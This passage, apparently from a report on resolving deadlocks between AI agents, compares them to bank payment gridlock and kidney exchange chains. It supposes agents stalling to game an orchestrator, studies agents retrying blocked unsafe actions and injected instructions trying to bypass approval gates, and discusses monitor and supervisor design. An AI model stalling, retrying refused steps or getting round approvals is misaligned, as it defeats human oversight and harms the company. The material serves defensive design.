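The first donor in a kidney chain plays much the same role as the central bank's loan to C. But the central bank could have lent to any of the three banks by changing only the amount, whereas the first kidney has to be compatible with the first patient. Unlike the donor, the central bank also gets back what it gave.

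Both arrangements can work for agents. Suppose the venue's agent won't send a floor plan until it has the deposit, and the company's agent won't pay the deposit until it has the floor plan. A service that both companies trust could collect the floor plan and the money, check them, and pass them on together. For agents D and I, an unconditional gift of $500 could not start a chain, but the company's own hall could, because its address comes with no conditions.

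The chains also suggest a safer order for irreversible steps. Each patient receives a kidney before their relative gives one, so if the relative backs out, the next patient doesn't lose anything they already had. An orchestrator can likewise let each agent receive what it needs before that agent signs or pays for anything. In a closed loop, someone has to give before receiving anything, unless everyone acts at the same time.

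Caragiannis and colleagues study patients who bring two willing donors. One donor can join a loop while the other starts a chain, as long as the patient gets a kidney. In one of their examples, three patients get kidneys through the best loop alone, but four get them through a loop of two and a chain starting from the second donor. An agent with a spare output that others can use could help in a similar way.

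### Compute, quotas and budgets

Much of what agents wait for is processor time, permission to make more calls to a service, or money from a budget, and units of these are often interchangeable.

Suppose two agents each hold four identical processors but need six. If the orchestrator lends one of them two more, that agent can finish and return all six, which lets the other run. This is as simple as lending money to a bank, and nobody has to understand what the agents are working on.

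Fleischman and Dini propose clearing loops of unpaid invoices between companies in the same way as loops of payments between banks. If companies' agents bought services from one another, a clearing service could offset their invoices. This would settle only the payments, so any company waiting for a delivery would still have to wait.

Routine outputs are harder to classify because they can be interchangeable in one respect and not in another.

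| What the agent is waiting for | Do incoming units offset outgoing ones? | Does it matter which unit or supplier it gets? |
|---|---|---|
| $500 from the budget | Yes | No, unless the money is reserved for one purpose |
| An hour of processor time | Yes | No, if the processors are of the same type |
| The text of a particular PDF | No | Any competent worker can extract it, but the text of another PDF won't do |
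| A headcount | No | Any reliable count of the same guests will do |
| A plane ticket for a named speaker | Only as a count of seats | Yes |

For the PDF and the headcount, the orchestrator can switch suppliers, but it can't cancel one agent's debt against another's.

Resources that look interchangeable can have restrictions. A program may need more memory than a spare processor has, a quota may belong to one account, and a sponsor may have given money only for speakers' travel. The orchestrator has to check that the blocked agent can use such a resource before treating it like cash.

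The objection therefore holds for a large class of waits, probably including many of the most common ones, but not for the wait between agents D and I.

### Banks that create gridlock on purpose

Once a system reliably clears gridlocks, its users may have a reason to create them. Garratt, Lu and Tian (2023), in *How Banks Create Gridlock to Save Liquidity*, found that Canadian banks were creating gridlocks within weeks of a new payment system, Lynx, opening on 30 August 2021.

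Lynx has two payment streams. Both settle payments one at a time, but one also has a resolver, which looks for queued payments that it can settle together. Nearly all payments went through the stream with the resolver. A payment enters the queue there only if the bank has too little money in that stream, so banks can't choose to queue payments. At the time, the central bank was buying bonds during the pandemic, and the proceeds had left banks with plenty of money in their accounts, so the resolver had few queued payments to settle.

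The banks could use the resolver only if they made themselves short of money. Some began moving funds out of the stream, and on 16 September most of the large banks did so together. The operator, Payments Canada, had been holding information sessions to show them how much money was in the system and how little they were using the queue.

Average balances in the stream fell by 76%. The value of payments entering the queue each day rose from 23.7 billion to 53.6 billion Canadian dollars, and the average dollar arrived about 20 minutes later than before. The change lasted, and conversations with the banks' cash managers largely supported the explanation that the banks were trying to save money.

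The drop in balances overstates the saving, because much of that money had been sitting unused. A better measure is the largest amount by which each bank's outgoing payments exceeded its incoming ones during the day. By that measure, the banks together needed about 25 billion dollars before the change and 22 billion after it, a difference that could be due to chance. But the value of payments settled per dollar needed rose by about 15%, a statistically significant increase.

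Garratt and colleagues explain the banks' behaviour with a simple game. Suppose two banks owe each other $1. Providing the dollar costs a bank 3 cents, moving money out of the stream costs 1 cent in staff time, and waiting for the resolver costs another cent. The table gives one bank's cost in cents.

| | The other bank provides money | The other bank withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| This bank provides money | 3 | 3 |
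| This bank withholds money | 1 | 2 |

Withholding is cheaper whatever the other bank does. In general, this holds when delaying the payment and moving the money cost less in total than providing it. If both banks withhold, each pays 2 cents instead of 3, so both benefit from the gridlock. Garratt and colleagues don't treat withholding as misconduct, and they suggest letting banks queue payments voluntarily so that they don't have to empty their accounts first.

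Caragiannis and colleagues point out that a kidney exchange patient who can get a transplant by offering one donor has a similar incentive to hide a second. They prove that fixed rules under which hiding a donor never benefits a patient can't guarantee more than half the greatest possible number of transplants. Rules that involve chance can do much better.

Another approach is to pay whoever goes first. Ates and colleagues propose showing banks a batch of payments and asking for bids. Suppose one bank would pay up to $5 for the batch to settle, and another wants at least $3 to provide the necessary money. The offers exceed the demands, so the batch settles, and the first bank pays the second $4, the midpoint. In simulations that used payment data from Peru, Switzerland and southern Africa, with computer models bidding in place of cash managers, 79% of the auctions succeeded on average. When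 the auctions covered all the payments in each ten-minute interval, the potential saving in money was modest, at 0.3% to 4.8%.

### When AI agents might stall

An AI agent could stall for the same reason as the Canadian banks only if it were allowed to wait and the orchestrator reliably stepped in when it did. Waiting would also have to save something the agent was instructed or trained to conserve, such as tokens or money, and that saving would have to outweigh the disadvantages of the delay. Finally, the agent would need to know how the orchestrator behaves, whether from its instructions, its training or notes on earlier runs.

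Suppose agent I has to chase guests for replies, and its instructions tell it to send as few messages as possible. If the orchestrator supplies an estimated headcount after one day and counts the task as finished, agent I follows its instructions better by never chasing anyone. It could do this without intending any harm.

This would be worse than what the banks did. When Lynx settles a queued payment, the recipient gets the full amount, but an estimated headcount is a poor substitute for a real one. The company would save a few messages but might pay thousands of dollars for empty seats. The orchestrator could reduce the incentive by leaving the task open until agent I delivered the real number.

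Several agents might need to communicate, as the banks did, to make such a change together. Copies of one model might not need to, because they tend to make the same choices, as in *DPBench*. But the philosophers in that test had nothing to gain from a deadlock, so their behaviour isn't evidence of deliberate stalling.

The most relevant experiment comes from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025) tested o3, an OpenAI language model, as a bank's cash manager in three short scenarios, each run ten times.

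| Scenario | The model's usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has $10 and two payments of $1 to make, and an urgent payment of $10 may come next | Delay both small payments | 10 |
| The bank has $10 and payments of $1 and $2 to make. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next | Send only the $1 | 9 |
| The bank must decide how much money to set aside at the start, given the costs of delay and the chances of incoming payments | Set aside $5 and rely on incoming payments for the rest | 8 |

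These numbers measure how consistent the answers were, not whether they were right. Aldasoro and Desai describe the second answer as less than optimal. Whichever of the two small payments the bank has sent, it can make the urgent payment if the incoming $2 arrives and can't if it doesn't. Sending the $1 payment therefore carries the same risk as sending the $2 payment and settles less.

In the first scenario, the model still delayed both payments in all ten runs when the chance of an urgent payment was only 0.5%. That may be prudent for one bank, but it could be harmful if every bank did it. If three banks in a circle each held $10 and owed the next bank $1, any of them could pay, and each would have $10 again after all three payments. If they all held back in case of an urgent payment, no money would move, even though there was no gridlock to clear.

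The experiment shows that a general-purpose model can weigh delay against the cost of money in simple cases without special training. In a further test, ChatGPT's agent mode filled in a form with similar questions and tended to refer suspicious payments to a person. But no real money moved, and the model considered only its own bank's costs, with no other banks to respond to and no resolver to exploit. The experiment therefore can't show whether such agents would coordinate or cause gridlock, either by accident or on purpose.

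Aldasoro and Desai warn that similar systems may act in sync, and suggest simulating many agents in one payment system. To test for deliberate stalling, researchers could run that simulation with and without a resolver, tell the agents which version they were in, and compare how much money they set aside in each.

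## When a blocked step should stay blocked

Agent C is waiting for the manager to approve the camera crew's fee. The manager may not have seen the request, may still be considering it, or may have said no without anyone recording it. The wait graph has the same arrow from C to the manager in each case. The orchestrator has to find out the reason for the wait before it intervenes, because a remedy that works for a missing headcount can be wrong for a missing approval.

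### Missing, refused or not approved

An output is missing when nobody has produced it yet, as with the headcount. An estimate or another source can stand in for it.

An output is refused when someone could supply it but declines. Suppose the venue wants a list of the guests' names, and agent I won't pass them on because the guests haven't agreed to that. The orchestrator could probably collect the names from the email log. Getting an output from another source makes sense after a crash, but here it would override the reason for the refusal. The orchestrator can instead ask whether the venue would accept a headcount, or drop the request. It should also record the refusal as an answer, or D will keep waiting for names that nobody will send.

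Sometimes a step has everything it needs except permission. An approval gate is a point at which a step may proceed only after a named person or system consents. Suppose the company requires the manager's approval for any contract above $3,000. At $50 per person, a contract for 80 guests costs $4,000, so D needs an approval as well as a headcount. D may sign only if

$$V \land A,$$

where $V$ means that D has the values it needs and $A$ means that the manager has approved the contract. An estimated headcount can make $V$ true. Nothing that the orchestrator calculates can make $A$ true.

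One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether better information would end the wait. D could stop waiting for the headcount if the orchestrator learned the exact number, but learning that the manager approves 95% of such contracts still wouldn't give D an approval.

### Why a release must not bypass an approval

The gate was created to stop certain contracts, so a blocked agent may be the intended result. The orchestrator can't tell from the wait alone. If it lets D sign a contract the manager would have refused, the company can't cancel it, whereas if D waits, it can usually still sign an approved contract the next day.

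An orchestrator can't safely break the deadlock by predicting the manager's answer. Suppose the manager approves 95 of every 100 contracts, and each of the other five would have cost the company $10,000. An orchestrator that always predicts approval is right 95% of the time but loses the company $50,000, because the manager's review only helps with the five contracts that should be rejected. Even a better predictor may not know what the manager knows, such as that the event is about to be cancelled. Automatic approval after a long wait would also let an agent get any contract signed by stalling.

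Releasing a blocked step can bypass an approval gate even when the gate itself is unchanged. If the orchestrator gives D an estimate of 59 guests, the contract costs $2,950, which is under the $3,000 limit and needs no approval. D can then raise the number to 80 the following week. The company should therefore apply the limit to later changes as well as to the first signature, and the orchestrator should estimate the guest count without regard to the limit.

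An approval should also cover only the action that the approver saw. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, describe software that enforces this outside the language model. It records the state of a workflow as a Petri net, a diagram in which actions move marks from place to place. Each approval adds one mark, and carrying out the approved action removes it. If there are no marks at the start, then at every moment

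$$\text{actions carried out} \le \text{approvals given}.$$

A second attempt fails because no mark is left. The software can also attach a digital fingerprint of the approved document to the mark. If the venue edited the contract after the manager approved it, the fingerprints would differ and D couldn't sign.

Gu and Zhu tested this in a simulation with 10,000 runs at each setting, using a script in place of an agent that deploys software. An injected instruction sometimes made the script try to deploy without approval, and the checks blocked every attempt. Without any checks, about 15% of runs ended in an unauthorised deployment even with no injected instruction, because the script sometimes acted too early. The simulation confirms that the rule works as designed, but because it used a script, it can't measure how often a real model would try to get around an approval.

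### An absent approver, a standoff and a harmful delay

The argument for keeping the gate assumes that someone is available to open it. Suppose the manager leaves for two weeks and the venue will hold the room for only three days. D will lose the room even though nobody has decided that D should stop.

The company can prepare for this by naming a deputy. A deputy's approval is valid as long as the deputy can also refuse and isn't the agent making the request. Agent B already has this role for the camera crew's fee. The company also has to stop agents from taking a refused request to another approver. For example, if the manager has refused a contract, D must not be able to ask the deputy the next day.

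If there is no deputy, the orchestrator can escalate the request to someone with authority over the gate. It can also give the request an expiry date. If nobody answers by Thursday, the request counts as refused, so D stops waiting and can look for a room that costs less than $3,000. The person responsible for the gate might instead decide in advance to treat silence as consent to booking a refundable hotel room, but that would be a poor rule for a contract that nobody can cancel.

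Two approvers can also deadlock. Suppose finance won't consider the contract until legal has approved the wording, and legal won't read it until finance has approved the price. The orchestrator can't supply either approval, but it can find out what each department needs. If finance only wants to know whether a change in the wording could raise the price, a lawyer can answer without approving anything.

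If each department is willing to approve as long as the other does, each can give a conditional approval. Both have then agreed to the same outcome, so the orchestrator can record the two approvals together, much as a central bank settles a loop of payments. If either department insists that the other finish approving first, someone senior to both has to decide which goes first.

Delay can be harmful too. Suppose a guest reports a severe nut allergy the evening before the event, any change to the catering order needs the manager's approval, and the manager is asleep. By morning, it may be too late for the caterer to change the order. The company could have allowed for this by authorizing agent I to ask the caterer to leave out nuts and tell the manager afterwards, but not to choose a new menu. The orchestrator could also phone the manager instead of sending another email.

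If no exception covers an emergency and nobody answers the phone, keeping the gate shut may hurt someone. But if the orchestrator could open any gate when it judged the delay harmful enough, a bad estimate or an email falsely claiming an emergency could open every gate in the company. Narrow exceptions that people write in advance seem safer.

### Safe and non-blocking supervisors

In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control, an engineering theory of controllers that can prevent some events but not others. Such a controller, called a supervisor, is a program that can block certain events depending on the state of the system. In a factory, it can stop a machine from starting, but it can't prevent a power cut. Gu and Zhu apply the theory to AI agents. Their supervisor can block an agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls, outside incidents or people's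 decisions.

A supervisor is safe if the system never reaches a forbidden state, whatever happens outside the supervisor's control. It is non-blocking if every state the system reaches still has a route to an acceptable ending. A supervisor that refuses everything may be safe, but the work never ends. Acceptable endings can include stopping without acting and handing the task to a person, so a workflow can be non-blocking even if one of its steps never happens. For the event, one such ending would be to drop the camera crew after a refusal.

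A computer can work out which events to refuse before the agents start:

1. List every state that the system could reach, and cross out the forbidden ones.
2. Cross out every state from which an event that the supervisor can't refuse leads to a crossed-out state.
3. Cross out every state that no longer has a route to an acceptable ending through the remaining states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing more to cross out.

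The supervisor then permits every tool call that leads to a remaining state. If the starting state is crossed out, no safe and non-blocking supervisor exists. Otherwise, this supervisor refuses only the calls it must.

### Deploying software under five sets of assumptions

Gu and Zhu's main example is an agent that prepares a software update. The agent runs tests and a security scan, asks a person to review the update, and starts a rollout, which puts the new software into service. At any time, an incident may freeze all deployments. A state is forbidden if an update went live during a freeze. A run can end with the update live, a failed check, a rejected review or an aborted rollout.

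They calculated the supervisor for five versions of the system. In all five, the supervisor can't prevent a freeze from starting or ending.

| System | Can the supervisor stop a rollout from completing? | States reached, out of all possible | Can an update go live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way to abort a rollout, and freezes never end | Yes | 20 of 27 | No |
| The agent can abort a rollout caught by a freeze | Yes | 20 of 28 | No |
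| The agent can abort, and freezes can end (a "thaw") | Yes | 28 of 30 | Yes |
| The agent can abort, freezes can end, and rollouts complete by themselves | No | 20 of 30 | No |
| As in the row above, with a separate step to publish the update | No | 30 of 32 | Yes |

If freezes never end, an incident can leave an approved update permanently undeployed, because the agent can't deploy it during a freeze. An incident could follow any approval, so the supervisor can keep every run able to finish only by refusing the approval. Adding an abort lets a rollout that has already started end, but it doesn't help an approved update whose rollout hasn't started. If freezes can end, the agent can deploy the update later, so the supervisor can permit the approval.

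The first three versions assume that the supervisor can hold a started rollout just short of completion. In practice, the deployment machinery usually finishes the job without asking the agent again. This allows the following sequence:

1. The agent starts a rollout while there is no freeze.
2. An incident freezes deployments.
3. The rollout completes, and the update goes live during the freeze.

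The supervisor can refuse only the start of a rollout. Relying on an abort isn't enough, because the rollout may complete before the agent aborts it. Since an incident could follow any start, a safe supervisor has to refuse every start, so no update is ever deployed. This is true even of supervisors that are allowed to leave work unfinished.

The calculation for the table also lets the supervisor refuse the reviewer's approval, which isn't realistic. If the supervisor can't refuse the reviewer's decision or the test results, no supervisor for the fourth version can be both safe and non-blocking, because an approved update would wait forever.

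The remedy is to split the rollout into two steps. The machinery first prepares the new software without putting it into service, and the agent then publishes it. If a freeze begins during preparation, the supervisor blocks publication until the freeze ends. This lets updates go live again, even if the reviewer's decision can't be refused.

### The last chance to refuse

The same reasoning applies to agent D's contract. Suppose D sends the venue a signed offer that the venue can accept within a week. If the company freezes its spending on Tuesday and the venue accepts on Wednesday, the company has a new contract despite the freeze. D's last chance to stop was before it sent the offer. If the venue signs first and D signs last, D can check for a freeze just before committing the company.

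Someone must therefore still be able to refuse an irreversible step after its slow, unpredictable parts have finished. The final action also has to take effect at once. If publishing an update took an hour and nobody could interrupt it, a freeze could begin during that hour and the original problem would return.

The finding that no update can ever go live depends on a standard of safety that rules out any possible freeze, however unlikely. At the rates Gu and Zhu use elsewhere for illustration, rollouts complete 50 times as fast as incidents arrive, so a freeze would begin during about one rollout in 51. A company might accept that risk for a small update. People can use the theory to identify where the risk comes from, but they still have to decide how much of it to accept.

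"Non-blocking" also means only that the work can finish, not that it will. A prepared update stopped by a freeze meets this requirement because the freeze may end, but if nobody ever lifts the freeze, the update never finishes.

The supervisor's guarantee holds only if the model matches the real system. Gu and Zhu give examples of how it can fail: the agent may have another way to reach the deployment service, an incident may freeze deployments without anyone reporting it to the supervisor, or a person may approve a malicious update, which the supervisor would then let through.

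### Facts that change during a stall

By the time someone breaks a long deadlock, the facts behind the blocked step may have changed. If D and I were stuck for three weeks, the venue may have raised its price or the manager may have withdrawn the approval, so D should check both before signing.

*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) sets out what such a check has to cover. In one example, an agent reads a supplier's certificate before placing an order. If the issuer revokes the certificate, the file doesn't change, so comparing it with a saved copy wouldn't reveal the revocation. The software has to check with the issuer that the certificate is still valid.

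They define two standards. The strict one allows an action only if everything the agent read is unchanged. The compatible one allows facts to have changed as long as the action meets all the current conditions. If the venue moved the event to an identical room one floor up, D could sign under the compatible standard but not under the strict one. But meeting the compatible standard doesn't establish that D would still make the same choice. A better room might now be available at half the price, even though the old contract still meets every condition.

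The software has to check changed facts together. Suppose D's contract costs $4,000, the event has other commitments of $5,000, and the spending limit is $10,000. If the other commitments rise to $6,000, the total is exactly $10,000, which is allowed. If the limit falls to $9,000 instead, the original $9,000 total is still allowed. If both happen, the $10,000 total exceeds the $9,000 limit.

An expiry date isn't enough to show that an approval is valid. A manager who approved a contract until Friday can withdraw the approval on Wednesday. And if the deadline is 5:00 on Friday, D could check at 4:59 and the signature could go through at 5:01, after the approval has expired. Under a proposal by He and Yu, whoever issued the approval reserves it for one specific action and promises to keep it in force until that action is complete. If the outcome is uncertain, the reservation stays in place.

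This works best inside a database, which can make a change and record the check as a single event. When the contract is with another company, a short gap remains between D's last check and when the venue receives the signature.

He and Yu also prove that no check can distinguish cases that give it the same information. Suppose the manager withdraws an approval in a phone call that nobody records. The orchestrator has the same information as if the approval were still valid. If it ever lets D sign on that information, it will sometimes be wrong, and if it never does, valid contracts will wait forever. The only solution is to record withdrawals where the orchestrator can find them.

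Their test results need some caution. They report that a prototype handled all 28 test cases correctly, but in one case, under the compatible standard, it accepted an order of 60 units on top of existing commitments of 45. The total of 105 exceeds the limit of 80.

### Needless blocks and missed ones

Stopping a step after every change would be safe but wasteful, because many changes don't matter. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how well different checks distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. They wrote 16 operations that agents might carry out on a company's computers, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or giving someone access. In most trials, another program changed something after the agent read the data but before it acted.

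Each harmful change was matched with a harmless one. For example, before an agent put a dataset into use, the data might fail validation (harmful) or only an audit number might change (harmless).

Zheng and colleagues compared three kinds of check. A global check stops the step if anything in the system has changed. A version check stops it if the record the agent read has a new version number. A condition check ignores version numbers and tests whether the listed requirements for the step still hold. They ran each check on 3,520 scripted attempts on a real database, 1,600 of which involved a harmless change. A separate test used five hazards that the lists of requirements didn't cover.

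| Check | Harmless changes that stopped the step | Attempts that ended safely with the work done | Unlisted hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 100% | 29.0% | 2 of 5 |
| Version | 80% | 38.1% | 2 of 5 |
| Condition | 0% | 74.4% | 5 of 5 |

The three checks that ran as part of the operation that changed the data let no unsafe actions through in the main test, whereas 45.5% of attempts without any check were unsafe. Checking first and then acting in a separate operation was just as bad as not checking, because the researchers timed each change to fall between the check and the action.

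The condition check did best except when its list omitted a requirement. In one of the five unlisted hazards, an approval expired after the agent had read it. The list required an approval but not that it be current, so the check let the agent grant access. The version check caught this because the expiry had changed the record. Both the global and version checks missed the two hazards in which the change was stored somewhere they didn't cover, such as a quota that had run out.

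The version check stopped 80% of harmless changes because the researchers designed the test so that four in five of them altered the record the agent had read. In another test, where 16 programs made changes at random times, the check needlessly stopped 4.8% of all attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were.

A version check can also let an unsafe change through if it uses the wrong version number. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 actions proposed by three small language models. When the check used the version number that the model had written, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change, compared with none when it used the number that the software had recorded as the agent read the data. In 43.7% of its proposals, one model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen. Sometimes the record had since advanced to that number, so the check passed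 even though the agent had read an older version. A larger model might copy numbers more reliably, but the software can record them without relying on the model.

If a contract can't be cancelled, failing to block D when necessary can cost the contract's full value, while blocking it needlessly only means checking the facts again. The orchestrator could therefore use a version check to see whether anything D relied on has changed. If so, it can test the listed conditions and show the change to a person before D signs. For a draft that agent I can delete, testing the conditions alone would be enough.

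### When an agent tries again

An agent whose step is refused may propose it again. Zheng and colleagues studied this with four small models, in cases where retrying was always unsafe. How often the models retried depended heavily on what they learned about the block.

| Information after the block | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
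| The version had changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A requirement had failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which requirement had failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

An orchestrator that stops D should therefore explain that the price has risen above the approved amount, rather than just report an error. It still has to block retries, since even the clearest explanation didn't prevent them all. Explanations can also help an attacker. Gu and Zhu note that a malicious instruction could make an agent test protected actions and learn from the refusals, so the explanation shouldn't reveal anything the agent isn't allowed to know.

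The order of the work can also reduce retries. In Gu and Zhu's model of the deployment agent, each refusal uses another model call. Suppose the agent tends to request deployment too early, but only when the tests have finished and the scan hasn't. If it does so 90% of the time, allowing the tests and the scan in either order adds an average of 4.4 refusals per run, while requiring the scan first adds only 1.2. The stricter supervisor refuses fewer requests because the tests can never finish before the scan.

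### A checklist for a release

Suppose the orchestrator discovers the deadlock between agents D and I after three weeks. The venue charges $50 per person and lets D change the guest count until a week before the event.

1. **Confirm the deadlock.** The orchestrator waits for any messages in transit and runs the procedure again. D, I and B are deadlocked.
2. **Find the reason for each wait.** The headcount and the address are missing, and nobody has refused to supply them. If someone had, the orchestrator would record the refusal and change the plan instead of releasing the step.
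3. **List the committed actions.** The two tickets and the 120 emails stand. The airline has confirmed both payments, so neither is in doubt.
4. **Choose a release and look for side effects.** After comparing the costs, the orchestrator decides to give D an estimate of 80 guests. The remaining budget covers both the venue and the camera crew, so D's contract won't block C.
5. **Get every approval that the freed step needs.** The manager approves a contract for 80 guests at a cost of up to $4,000. If the manager were away, the orchestrator would ask a deputy, and if nobody could approve the contract, D would stay blocked.
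6. **Keep the last chance to refuse as late as possible.** D asks the venue to sign first.
7. **Check the facts again just before committing.** The price has risen to $55 per person, so the contract now costs $4,400. D doesn't sign, and the orchestrator tells the manager why. The manager approves the higher amount, D repeats the check, and then it signs.
8. **Arrange the correction.** The orchestrator marks the headcount and B's budget as provisional. Agent I sends the invitations with a reply date early enough for D to change the number of guests, and any increase goes back to the manager for approval.
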